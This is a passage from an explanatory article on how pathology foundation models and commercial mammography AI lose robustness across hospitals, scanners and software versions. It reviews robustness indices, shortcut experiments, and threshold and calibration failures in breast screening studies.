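where $SO_i$ counts the neighbours of tile $i$ with the same class from other hospitals, and $OS_i$ counts those with another class from the same hospital. For the single tile above, the index is $3/(3+2) = 0.6$. It runs from 0 to 1, and tissue has the upper hand above 0.5. The calculation ignores other tiles from the same slide, which would be close anyway.

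PathoROB, a 2026 benchmark, uses this formula. An earlier version of the index divides the number of all neighbours of the same class by the number of all neighbours from the same hospital, which here gives $(4+3)/(4+2) = 1.17$. For the same set of neighbours, the earlier index is above 1 exactly when the PathoROB index is above 0.5, but the scores are not otherwise comparable.

### Ten encoders and five medical centres

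The earlier version comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They took 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection of tumour slides. The tiles came from five medical centres and showed cancers of the breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach. They calculated the index for ten foundation models, using the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile. Only Virchow2, the successor to Virchow, scored above one, at 1.2. Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and its successor UNI2-h 0.93. Phikon-v2, an encoder from the French company Owkin, scored lowest, at 0.74.

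Two tiles picked at random from the dataset share a cancer type 21% of the time and a medical centre equally often, so an encoder that produced random embeddings would score 1. An encoder that grouped the cancers perfectly and ignored the centre would score about 4. Virchow2's embeddings therefore reflect cancer type only slightly more than medical centre.

A linear classifier trained on the embeddings identified the medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, but the cancer type with only 69 to 83%. De Jong and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each tile the most common class among the tiles with the most similar embeddings. With this method, only Virchow2 identified the cancer type more accurately than the centre.

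They then traced the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes, using only breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre didn't matter, about one in five of the wrong-class neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

A trained classifier might learn to ignore the centre, so de Jong and colleagues also checked the linear classifier. The tiles it got wrong tended to be ones where the nearest-neighbour method made centre-related mistakes. This is weaker evidence, since a tile that is hard to classify would be hard for both methods.

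### PathoROB

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, published by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, presents PathoROB, a benchmark of about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes. The team tested 20 foundation models on it, and all 20 had robustness deficits, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works. Classifiers could identify a tile's hospital from its embedding with 88 to 98% accuracy. In Phikon-v2's embeddings, lymph-node tiles separated first by hospital and then into tumour and healthy tissue, while in Virchow2's the order was reversed.

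The scores in the study's 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). But such overall scores hide large differences between datasets. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recalculated the index for 20 encoders. It ranged from 0.624 to 0.960 on oesophageal tissue, from 0.464 to 0.898 on four TCGA cancers and from 0.009 to 0.842 on Camelyon. UNI scored 0.880 on the oesophageal tissue, 0.673 on the TCGA cancers and 0.108 on Camelyon. Camelyon contains lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, and one hospital's slides are visibly more purple than the other's.

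Phikon, the predecessor of Phikon-v2, has the lowest Camelyon score, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier on its embeddings still distinguished tumour from healthy tissue with 95.5% accuracy. Both results are possible because most of a tile's close neighbours match it on both class and hospital. Such tiles made up 86 to 93% of the neighbours that Grisi and colleagues examined on Camelyon, depending on the encoder. As long as the labelled data include tumour and healthy tissue from each hospital, a tumour tile's nearest neighbours can be other tumour tiles from its own hospital. If the data lack tumour tiles from that hospital, the nearest neighbours are often healthy tiles from the same hospital.

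### Linking the hospital to the diagnosis

Kömen and colleagues tested what happens when the training data let a classifier use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting the class. They trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings, using training sets in which class and hospital were linked more and more closely. They varied how many samples of each class came from each hospital, but kept the totals for each class and each hospital fixed. The test set stayed balanced.

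They measured the link between class and hospital with Cramér's $V$, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when one determines the other. With two classes and two hospitals of equal size, if hospital A supplies a share $a$ of the tumour tiles and $1-a$ of the healthy ones, then $V = |2a - 1|$. In the earlier two-scanner example, $a$ was 0.8, so $V$ was 0.6.

BIFOLD describes one resulting error, in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that had mostly supplied healthy tissue during training. In a clinic, this kind of error could mean a missed cancer.

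Grisi and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 20 encoders. The ones with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy (rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.92 on the three datasets). A developer can therefore use the index to identify a risk of shortcuts before building a clinical model. The correlation fell to between 0.65 and 0.84 on tiles from hospitals absent from the training data. Accuracy at a new hospital also depends on how well the classifier generalizes to unfamiliar images, whether or not it learned the shortcut.

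They also ran a version with whole prostate biopsies, half from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and half from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. The task was to tell cancer from benign tissue. They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above guessing:

$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - c}$$

Here $a(V)$ is the accuracy when the link has strength $V$, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes. A fall from 60% to 50% gives $g = -1$ because accuracy has dropped to chance, while a fall from 95% to 79% gives about $-0.35$. Both falls are about 17% of the starting accuracy.

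Averaged over all strengths of the link from 0 to 1, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath, all encoders that produce one embedding for a whole slide. The choice of encoder clearly matters, but the average includes extreme training sets in which all the cancers come from one hospital, which a careful developer would notice. A link of 0.6 is easier to miss, especially if nobody has recorded which scanner produced each image.

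### What the index leaves out

PathoROB's index has a weakness that affects Camelyon most. A tile counts only if at least one of its nearest neighbours matches it on exactly one of the two properties. Grisi and colleagues followed PathoROB's rule of using the number of neighbours that gives the best tissue classification, which was 11 on Camelyon. The first neighbour to match on exactly one property typically appeared at about position 149, so only 10 to 46% of the tiles counted, depending on the encoder. UNI's score of 0.108 is based on fewer than one tile in ten, and each encoder is scored on a different set of tiles.

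Their alternative looks as far out as necessary. For each tile, it takes the average distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and the average distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same hospital. The margin is

$$m = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means that tissue has more influence than the hospital. If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Virchow2 and CONCH, the best encoders on Camelyon, also had a median margin of 0.2. UNI's median was −0.03, which is close to a tie and much less extreme than its index suggests. The margin and the index rank the encoders in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon.

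Because every tile gets a margin, this measure also shows that even encoders with a good median margin had some tiles for which the hospital mattered more than the tissue. The margin was zero or less for 12.9% of Camelyon tiles with Virchow2, 65.1% with UNI and 99.3% with Hibou-L.

Neither measure tests diagnostic quality, and an encoder that captures less information of every kind will also capture less about the hospital. Grisi and colleagues included an encoder trained only on ordinary photographs. Its robustness index on Camelyon was 0.561, about five times UNI's, but it was less accurate at telling tumour from healthy tissue (91.9%, compared with 98.2% for UNI).

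The more accurately a classifier could identify the hospital from an encoder's output, the lower that encoder's margin tended to be (rank correlation −0.94). Aubreville, by contrast, found almost no relationship between how easily a scanner could be identified and how much accuracy a detector lost. The results may differ because hospital identification and the margin both depend on which tiles are close together, so some correlation between them is expected. Aubreville compared the scanner trace with errors on an actual task, which is a harder test.

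An encoder can also pick up traces of individual slides within one hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate biopsies, each from a different Radboud patient. Classifiers using embeddings from seven encoders identified which slide a tile came from with 81 to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Slide identity remained easy to recognise after they converted the images to greyscale, so colour was not the only clue. A classifier trained and tested on tiles from the same slide recognised tissue types and cancer patterns with 72 to 80% accuracy, but only 47 to 60% on a slide it had not seen.

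Some of that gap is probably real biology. Each slide came from a different patient, and one patient's cancer can look different from another's.

### More encouraging results from sarcomas

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, were more optimistic. They studied 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, including sarcomas and tumours that resemble them. They trained classifiers on slides stained and scanned by one English hospital, then tested them on 813 slides from 74 hospitals, all scanned on the same make of scanner. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

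| Encoder | Slides from the training hospital | Slides from 74 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI, second version | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% |
| CONCH, version 1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% |
| ResNet-50, an older design | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The best foundation models lost 6 to 10 points, while the older network lost more than 35. In a July 2026 benchmark, twelve pathology foundation models also withstood eleven artificial image changes better than older convolutional networks. So foundation models can be much more robust than their predecessors and still lose accuracy in another hospital.

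Chai and colleagues then added 121 slides from outside hospitals to the 835 training slides. Accuracy on the varied test set rose significantly for Google Path Foundation, CONCH and UNI. The change was not significant for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, which had lost less accuracy to begin with.

To isolate the scanner's effect, they took eight cases of each tumour, all stained in one laboratory, and scanned them on three machines. They trained a separate classifier on each machine's images and tested all of them on images from an Aperio scanner. TITAN and UNI did consistently well whichever scanner produced the training images. CONCH, PRISM and Virchow were noticeably less accurate when the training images came from a different scanner than the Aperio, although Virchow had been robust to other hospitals' stains.

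They plotted the embeddings of 1,243 images, which grouped mainly by diagnosis, with smaller groups by scanner inside UNI's clusters. This part of their evidence is weaker than it looks because the tissue came from 14 patients, one for each diagnosis. Thirty laboratories had each stained sections cut from the same 14 blocks. A cluster of synovial sarcoma images is therefore also a cluster of images of one person's tumour, and the plot can't show whether the images group by diagnosis or by patient.

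### A collapse in prostate grading

Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) got much worse results in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*. They built models that grade prostate biopsies from 0 to 5, using eleven frozen pathology encoders and one trained on ordinary photographs. The model built on UNI had a weighted kappa of 0.888 when the training and test slides both came from a mix of Radboud and Karolinska, but only 0.247 when it was trained on Radboud slides alone and tested on Karolinska's. The lower figure had a standard deviation of 0.138 over ten training runs, so it also depended heavily on chance. Kappa fell by a large amount for all twelve encoders.

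The lower average grade of Karolinska's biopsies explains little of the drop. The drop was only slightly smaller with equal numbers of each grade at both hospitals, and changing the mix of grades within Radboud had a small effect.

That leaves the images and the grading. Radboud used a 3DHistech scanner, while Karolinska used Leica and Hamamatsu machines. In plots of the embeddings, the two hospitals formed separate clusters, and Karolinska's slides split into two groups, probably one per scanner. Gustafsson and Rantalainen also cite an experiment in which scanning identical tissue sections on different machines left scanner-specific patterns in the embeddings. But the hospitals also differed in staining and patients, and pathologists often disagree about prostate grades. If the two hospitals applied the grades differently, some of the apparent errors would be disagreements between pathologists.

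The scanner alone probably accounts for only part of the collapse. In the three-scanner prostate study described earlier, a UNI-based model's grades agreed between scanners with a weighted kappa of 0.905. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.905 measures agreement between scans rather than with a pathologist and the model may have trained on more varied slides, but the gap between them is very large.

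Adding more Radboud slides to the training set improved results at Radboud but not at Karolinska. Gustafsson and Rantalainen then kept the training set at 4,000 slides and replaced some of the Radboud slides with Karolinska slides. Even a small share brought performance at Karolinska close to that of a model trained only on slides from there. The frozen embeddings must therefore have contained enough information to grade Karolinska's slides, but the classifier had not learned to use it from Radboud slides alone.

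### Why the studies disagree

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) tested eight encoders on 621 slides of six types of skin tumour. The slides came from two Spanish hospitals, one using a Roche scanner and the other a Philips scanner. The classifier built on Virchow2 had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each tumour type), at 86.8%. CONCH and KEEP had weaker hospital traces than Virchow2 but reached only 83.0% and 81.8%. PLIP had the strongest trace and the lowest accuracy, 67.5%.

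The training and test sets both included slides from both hospitals, so the classifiers were never tested on slides from a new hospital. Under those conditions, an encoder can have a clear hospital trace and still give the best results, as Virchow2 did. Training on Radboud slides and testing on Karolinska slides is a much harder test.

The skin study also shows how misleading it is to compare index values between datasets. Meseguer and colleagues used the earlier formula, and Virchow2 scored 0.785, well below its 1.2 on the TCGA tiles. But with six tumour types and only two hospitals, two random slides share a hospital 51% of the time and a tumour type 20% of the time. Random embeddings would score 0.40 on this dataset, compared with 1 on the TCGA tiles, so the lower score does not mean that Virchow2 was less robust on skin.

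The task matters too. TITAN did very well on sarcomas but lost 18.9% of its above-chance accuracy in the prostate shortcut experiment. That experiment used deliberately skewed training data, which would account for some of the difference. The 14 soft-tissue diagnoses also include tumours that look quite different from each other, whereas neighbouring prostate grades differ subtly. Grisi and colleagues found that the median margin became negative for all four whole-slide encoders when they sorted prostate biopsies into six grade groups rather than cancer and benign, but they caution that the set of biopsies had also changed.

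A little algebra explains how one encoder can be robust for one diagnosis and fragile for another. Suppose that moving to a new hospital adds the same vector $d$ to every embedding $z$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then gives

$$w \cdot (z + d) + b = (w \cdot z + b) + w \cdot d$$

If $d$ is at right angles to $w$, the last term is zero, so no score changes even if the hospital can be identified perfectly from the embedding. A classifier for another disease has different weights, and the same $d$ could raise or lower all its scores. Real differences between hospitals are less uniform than this, but a trace still does harm only where it overlaps with what the classifier uses.

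A good robustness score helps to choose which encoders to try first, but it can't replace a test of the finished clinical model at another hospital. For example, CONCH was among the top five encoders by median margin on all three of the datasets that Grisi and colleagues used, and its hospital trace was weak on skin. But in several of Gustafsson and Rantalainen's tests, it was among the worst at transferring from Radboud data to Karolinska data, while its successor, CONCH 1.5, was among the best.

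### Larger models and more varied data

Kömen and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on more data tended to be more robust. Ebbert and Della Corte give the correlation in the preprint as 0.692. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more diverse training data did best, along with vision-language models. But encoders from different developers differ in many ways at once. Comparing successive or larger versions from the same developer removes some of those differences. The table uses Grisi and colleagues' scores on PathoROB's scale.

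| Encoders compared | Slides used in pretraining | Camelyon | TCGA | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI → UNI2-h | 100,000 → over 350,000 | 0.108 → 0.515 | 0.673 → 0.711 | 0.880 → 0.916 |
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 1.5 million → 3.1 million | 0.751 → 0.806 | 0.697 → 0.771 | 0.935 → 0.954 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 500,000 → over 1 million | 0.659 → 0.664 | 0.707 → 0.775 | 0.911 → 0.940 |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 6,000 → 58,000 | 0.009 → 0.019 | 0.577 → 0.550 | 0.772 → 0.741 |
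| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | over 1 million for both | 0.057 → 0.013 | 0.600 → 0.577 | 0.774 → 0.624 |

More data and larger networks often come with better robustness, but they don't guarantee it. Scores improved on every dataset in the first three pairs. Phikon-v2, however, scored lower than Phikon on two of the three datasets, although it was trained on about ten times as many slides and its network is more than three times as large. Hibou-L scored lower than Hibou-B on all three, although it is also more than three times the size and was trained on over twice as many tiles.

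Small encoders can also do well. H0-mini, a distilled copy of H-optimus-0 with less than a tenth of its weights, scored higher than the original on all three datasets. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* cites a similar result on PLISM, a dataset made for testing differences in stain and scanner. The July 2026 benchmark of artificial image changes found that mid-sized encoders were about as resilient as the largest. Further training raised the index of every encoder tested in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

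Results on actual diagnoses give less support to scale. In the prostate study, the newer versions of UNI, Virchow and H-optimus transferred to Karolinska only slightly better than the originals, and not in every test. H0-mini had a better index than H-optimus-0 but no clear advantage over it at Karolinska. Ebbert and Della Corte found that Virchow2 classified tiles from unseen slides less accurately than Virchow (47.2% compared with 50.8%). HistoEncoder, a small model trained only on prostate tissue, was the best of their seven encoders at 59.7%. With nine slides, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and HistoEncoder also received larger image tiles than the others.

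Perhaps variety matters more than quantity in pretraining data. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reaches that conclusion for accuracy on clinical tasks, rather than for robustness to hospitals. Virchow2 does not fit this idea neatly. It is one of the most robust encoders, but Meseguer and colleagues note that 85% of its pretraining slides came from a single institution.

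The variety of hospitals in the pretraining data also cannot be the whole explanation, because Midnight-12k and Phikon performed very differently after pretraining on similar data. The developers of both used only TCGA slides, which come from many hospitals, and Midnight-12k needed just 12,000 of them. Midnight-12k had the highest median margin of all 20 encoders on the TCGA and oesophageal datasets, but only the seventh highest on Camelyon. Phikon was near the bottom on all three. Familiarity with TCGA probably helped Midnight-12k somewhat on the TCGA dataset, but Phikon had the same familiarity. The two encoders also differ in network size and training method.

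To settle the question, researchers would have to pretrain the same network by the same method on slides from one hospital and on an equal number from many, which none of these comparisons did.

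## Why a fixed decision threshold fails on a new scanner

A clinical model compares each patient's score with a decision threshold, which the developer usually set on images from other machines. If a new scanner raises or lowers all the scores, the model can rank patients as well as before and still give many of them the wrong result, even if it is built on an encoder with a good robustness index.

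### A shift of one unit

Suppose a model gives each patient a raw score, or logit. On the old scanner, the logits of diseased patients follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of healthy patients follow a bell curve of the same width with a mean of −1. The threshold is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%, and lies one standard deviation from each mean. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 84%. The difference between a random diseased patient's logit and a random healthy patient's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

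$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.92$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

The hospital then buys a new scanner that lowers every logit by 1. The last column of the table shows results for a scanner that raises every logit by 1.

| | Old scanner | Logits 1 lower | Logits 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 50% | 98% |
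| Specificity | 84% | 98% | 50% |
| Missed cases per 100 cancers | 16 | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms per 1,000 healthy patients | 159 | 23 | 500 |

Subtracting 1 from every logit doesn't change their order, so AUC stays the same. The embedding still contains the information the classifier uses, and moving the threshold to −1 would restore the old sensitivity and specificity.

The predicted probabilities are also wrong on the new scanner. If half the patients have the disease, the true log-odds of disease for a patient with logit $x$ are $2x$ on the old scanner and $2(x+1)$ on the new one. A patient with a logit of 0 therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease on the old scanner and an 88% chance on the new one, but the model gives 50% for both.

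F1 falls too, from 0.84 to 0.66. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes a small network for recognising dividing cells, distilled from H-optimus-0. Its F1 on an unfamiliar scanner was 0.725, and changing only the cutoff raised it to 0.760.

Real scanners don't shift every score by exactly the same amount, but the example is a fair first approximation. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* describes the effect of a scanner as a nearly linear offset, in which the cloud of embeddings keeps its shape and mostly just moves. If every tile embedding moves by the same vector $d$, so does the slide's weighted average, as long as the tile weights stay the same:

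$$\sum_i a_i (z_i + d) = \sum_i a_i z_i + d$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to one, so every slide's logit changes by $w \cdot d$, as in the earlier calculation for a change of hospital. However, according to the same paper, corrections to the embeddings reduce the scanner's effect but don't remove it entirely. A real change of scanner therefore also reorders some patients, which lowers AUC.

### The same 384 slides on five scanners

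The best evidence on pathology foundation models comes from a Karolinska Institute team that includes Gustafsson and Rantalainen, who ran the prostate-grading study. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used breast-tumour slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital. The team scanned every slide on five devices: two Grundium models, a Philips and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XR machines. Differences between the scans therefore could not come from the patients, tissue or stain. The two Hamamatsu machines were the same model and served as a control, since a robust encoder should produce almost identical outputs for their images.

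The researchers brought all the images to the same resolution, cut them into tiles and ran them through 14 frozen encoders. Thirteen were pathology models, and the other was a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs. Averaging the tile embeddings gave one embedding per slide and scanner. They then compared the scanners in five ways:

- **Cosine distance** (one minus cosine similarity) between two scans of the same slide.
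- **Match rate**, which is how often a slide's nearest neighbour among another scanner's images is the same slide.
- **Mantel correlation**, which is high if patients who are far apart on one scanner are also far apart on the other.
- **Average distance between patients** on a single scanner, which shows how spread out the embeddings are.
- **Shared neighbours**, the proportion of a patient's nearest neighbours that stay the same on all five scanners.

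The match rate between the smaller Grundium scanner and the Philips was 81.8% for CONCH 1.5 but only 25.8% for Phikon-v2. Guessing would find the right slide about once in 384 attempts, so even Phikon-v2's embeddings retained a good deal of information about each patient. The match rate between the two Hamamatsu machines was nearly perfect for every encoder, though Virchow's embeddings still separated the two machines' images slightly.

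The ResNet-50 shows why one measure is not enough. It had the smallest cosine distance between scans of the same slide but was near the bottom on match rate and Mantel correlation, because its embeddings had collapsed into a small region where all the patients were close together. As a hypothetical example, if two scans of one slide are 0.02 apart but another patient's scan is only 0.01 away, the nearest neighbour will be the wrong person. An encoder that gave every slide the same embedding would have a cosine distance of zero but could not tell patients apart.

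CONCH, CONCH 1.5 and H0-mini did well on most of the measures. Virchow2 was among the weakest on several, although it had one of the better robustness indices. These results are compatible because the index depends only on tissue class, while the much stricter shared-neighbour measure requires the same individual patients to stay close together.

### Stable AUC, unstable decisions

Thiringer and colleagues then trained slide-level classifiers on American breast-tumour slides from TCGA and tested them on the Stockholm slides. Three of the five tasks were to predict whether the tumour was positive for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor or the protein HER2, which help doctors choose drugs. The other two were about tumour grade. The researchers trained each classifier ten times on different parts of the American data.

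AUC was similar on most scanners. The main exception was grading, where most encoders had consistently lower AUCs on the smaller Grundium, which has half the magnification of the others. The transformer-based encoders had similar AUCs, with UNI and H-optimus slightly ahead. Judged by AUC alone, nearly all these encoders would look safe to use on all five scanners.

The decisions were less stable. To measure agreement, the researchers treated the five scanners as five doctors judging the same patients and calculated Fleiss' kappa,

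$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is how often two scanners lead to the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCH 1.5 on the oestrogen receptor.

With a kappa of 0.4, more than half of the positive results from a classifier that calls 10% of scans positive would become negative on another scanner. If a classifier calls a share $p$ of all scans positive, a slide that is positive on one scanner will be positive on another with an average probability of $p + \kappa(1-p)$. For a $p$ of 10%, which is close to the 8.8% of Stockholm patients who had HER2-positive tumours, this probability is 46% with a kappa of 0.4 and 87% with a kappa of 0.85.

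Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, so a classifier that makes the same mistakes on every scanner can still have a high kappa. The ResNet-50, for example, had fairly high agreement across scanners on HER2 despite its poor AUC.

The researchers plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, the points would lie on the diagonal. The points for the two Hamamatsu scanners nearly did. For most other pairs, the points shifted away from the diagonal in a consistent direction, by an amount that depended on the encoder. The close agreement between the Hamamatsu scanners makes random variation between scans an unlikely explanation for these shifts.

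This comparison doesn't directly test calibration, because it leaves out the true diagnoses. But the patients were the same on every scanner, so the true frequency of each diagnosis was also the same. If a model gives systematically higher probabilities on one scanner's images than on another's, it can't be well calibrated on both.

H0-mini kept patients' neighbours stable, and its decisions agreed across scanners more often than those of H-optimus-0. But its probabilities shifted clearly between a Hamamatsu scanner and the smaller Grundium. CONCH 1.5 was steadier, but neither it nor CONCH was among the best at the tasks. Thiringer and colleagues conclude that none of the 14 encoders was robust enough.

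That conclusion applies to encoders used without correction, because the researchers deliberately left out colour normalisation and other scanner-specific processing that a commercial product might include. They also kept every encoder frozen. They studied one type of tissue from one hospital, and other tissues could be more or less sensitive. They didn't align the tiles between scanners, so two scans of a slide were cut up slightly differently, although the control pair suggests that this mattered little.

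There is less evidence for other kinds of image, but *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that frozen blood-cell encoders also lose calibration on images from other scanners. It recommends recalibrating for each scanner or site.

### A software update in Scottish breast screening

Breast screening has the clearest examples of threshold failure in commercial products. Women in the UK screening programme have mammograms (breast X-rays) every three years, and the service recalls those with suspicious images for more tests. The studies below don't describe their AI programs as adapted foundation models, so they are evidence about the effect of equipment but not inherited flaws.

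In one evaluation, researchers ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 screening exams from 2016 to 2019 in Grampian, north-east Scotland, without letting it affect anyone's care. Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, and its maker had set a threshold of 0.1117 in advance. Mia had been trained on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but nobody had evaluated it on the Hologic model used in Grampian, the Selenia Dimensions.

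The product's AUC was 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% that the service itself recalled. A hospital that relied on the AUC would have expected the product to work well, but the recalls would have overwhelmed its clinics.

The maker then used some of the local exams to set a new threshold of 0.2938, which exposed a second problem. The recall rate suddenly jumped on four mammography machines, on a different date for each. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an update of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

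Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. A sudden rise in cancer is an unlikely explanation, because the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed and a change in the population would not have followed the update schedule of four separate machines.

To keep the recall rate steady, the maker had to raise the threshold from 0.2712 for images from before the update to 0.4319 for those from after it. If the scores are read as probabilities, this doubles the odds of cancer needed for the program to recall a woman. The table gives the results on the 45,444 exams that the maker had not used to set these thresholds, which included 303 cancers that the service had found at screening.

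| | Women recalled | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

With the new thresholds, Mia recalled about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 more cancers. It still recalled more than twice as many women as the human reader did.

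These results are from an old version of one product and should not be used to judge current products. The way the product failed is still relevant because machine software changes often. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography exams with at least nine software configurations from Hologic alone. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* uses the Scottish case to argue that a screening programme buys a specific version of an AI system, calibrated for specific hardware, and that both change during the contract.

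### More recent screening studies

Google's breast-screening AI had a similar problem with the same Hologic model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The AI detected more cancers overall than the first human reader, but it recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from the newer Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% for the older Lorad Selenia. The two machines imaged different women, so the equipment may not account for the whole difference.

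The researchers then ran the program live at two London services, again without affecting care. They had chosen each threshold using images from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. AUC was 0.98 in both periods, but after two weeks the program was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had wanted the program to stay within two percentage points of the human reader. A new threshold lowered its rates to 6.7% and 10%, which met the target at the first service but not at the second, where the human rate was then 4.7%.

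Kelly and colleagues attribute the change to several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of patients and human readers who had become more selective, so the live test can't isolate the effect of equipment. It does show that a threshold can become unsuitable while AUC stays the same, even in a recent system from a large company.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, compared three machines within one Swiss programme. They used iCAD's ProFound AI to score 22,673 exams from 2022 and 2023 on a scale from 0 to 100. They first chose 23 as the single threshold because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the machines. They then chose a separate threshold for each machine in the same way. The cancers in the table are those that the programme's radiologists had found.

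| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers missed at 23 | Machine's own threshold | Flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

With one threshold for all machines, the program missed more than a third of the cancers in images from the Philips machine. Its scores for those images averaged about ten points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. According to an iCAD executive, most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

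Separate thresholds helped, but the AI still missed eight cancers on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. That may be too pessimistic, because the Philips threshold still flagged the smallest share of exams, and a lower one might have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. However, the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same patients, so all the results in the right half of the table look somewhat better than they would on new exams.

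The scores can mislead radiologists as well. In this study, the typical cancer scored 28 on the Philips scanner but about 75 on the other two. A radiologist who reads images from all three and has learned that cancers usually score above 50 might dismiss a real tumour on a Philips image.

A hospital probably can't rely on a standard correction for each manufacturer. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish exams from GE and Philips machines. They set each threshold to match the radiologists' cancer detection on one manufacturer's images and applied it to the other's. Thresholds from GE images were too low for Philips images, which raised cancer detection by 11 to 33% but increased false positives by 63 to 442%, depending on the AI system. Thresholds from Philips images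 were too high for GE images and lowered cancer detection by 13 to 33%. In the Swiss study, however, the Philips machine needed the lower threshold. The right correction therefore seems to depend on the combination of AI system and machine, and perhaps on the machine's model and settings.

AUC also differed between the two manufacturers for all three Swedish systems. A change of machine can affect how well a system ranks cases as well as which threshold is appropriate, and resetting the threshold does not correct the ranking.

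### What AUC tables leave out

Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the breast-screening program Transpara on 17,777 exams (*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, 2023). Its AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on Hologic ones, and they concluded that its accuracy did not depend on the manufacturer.

Their results at a fixed threshold are less reassuring. Sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, while specificity was 86.4% and 89.7%. Hologic's lower sensitivity and higher specificity at the same AUC match the pattern in the one-unit example, though the effect is much weaker. The difference in sensitivity could be chance, because there were only 81 cancers on Siemens and 33 on Hologic. The difference in specificity is far too large to be chance in a sample of more than 17,000 healthy women. On Siemens machines,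 13.6% of healthy women got a false alarm, compared with 10.3% on Hologic.

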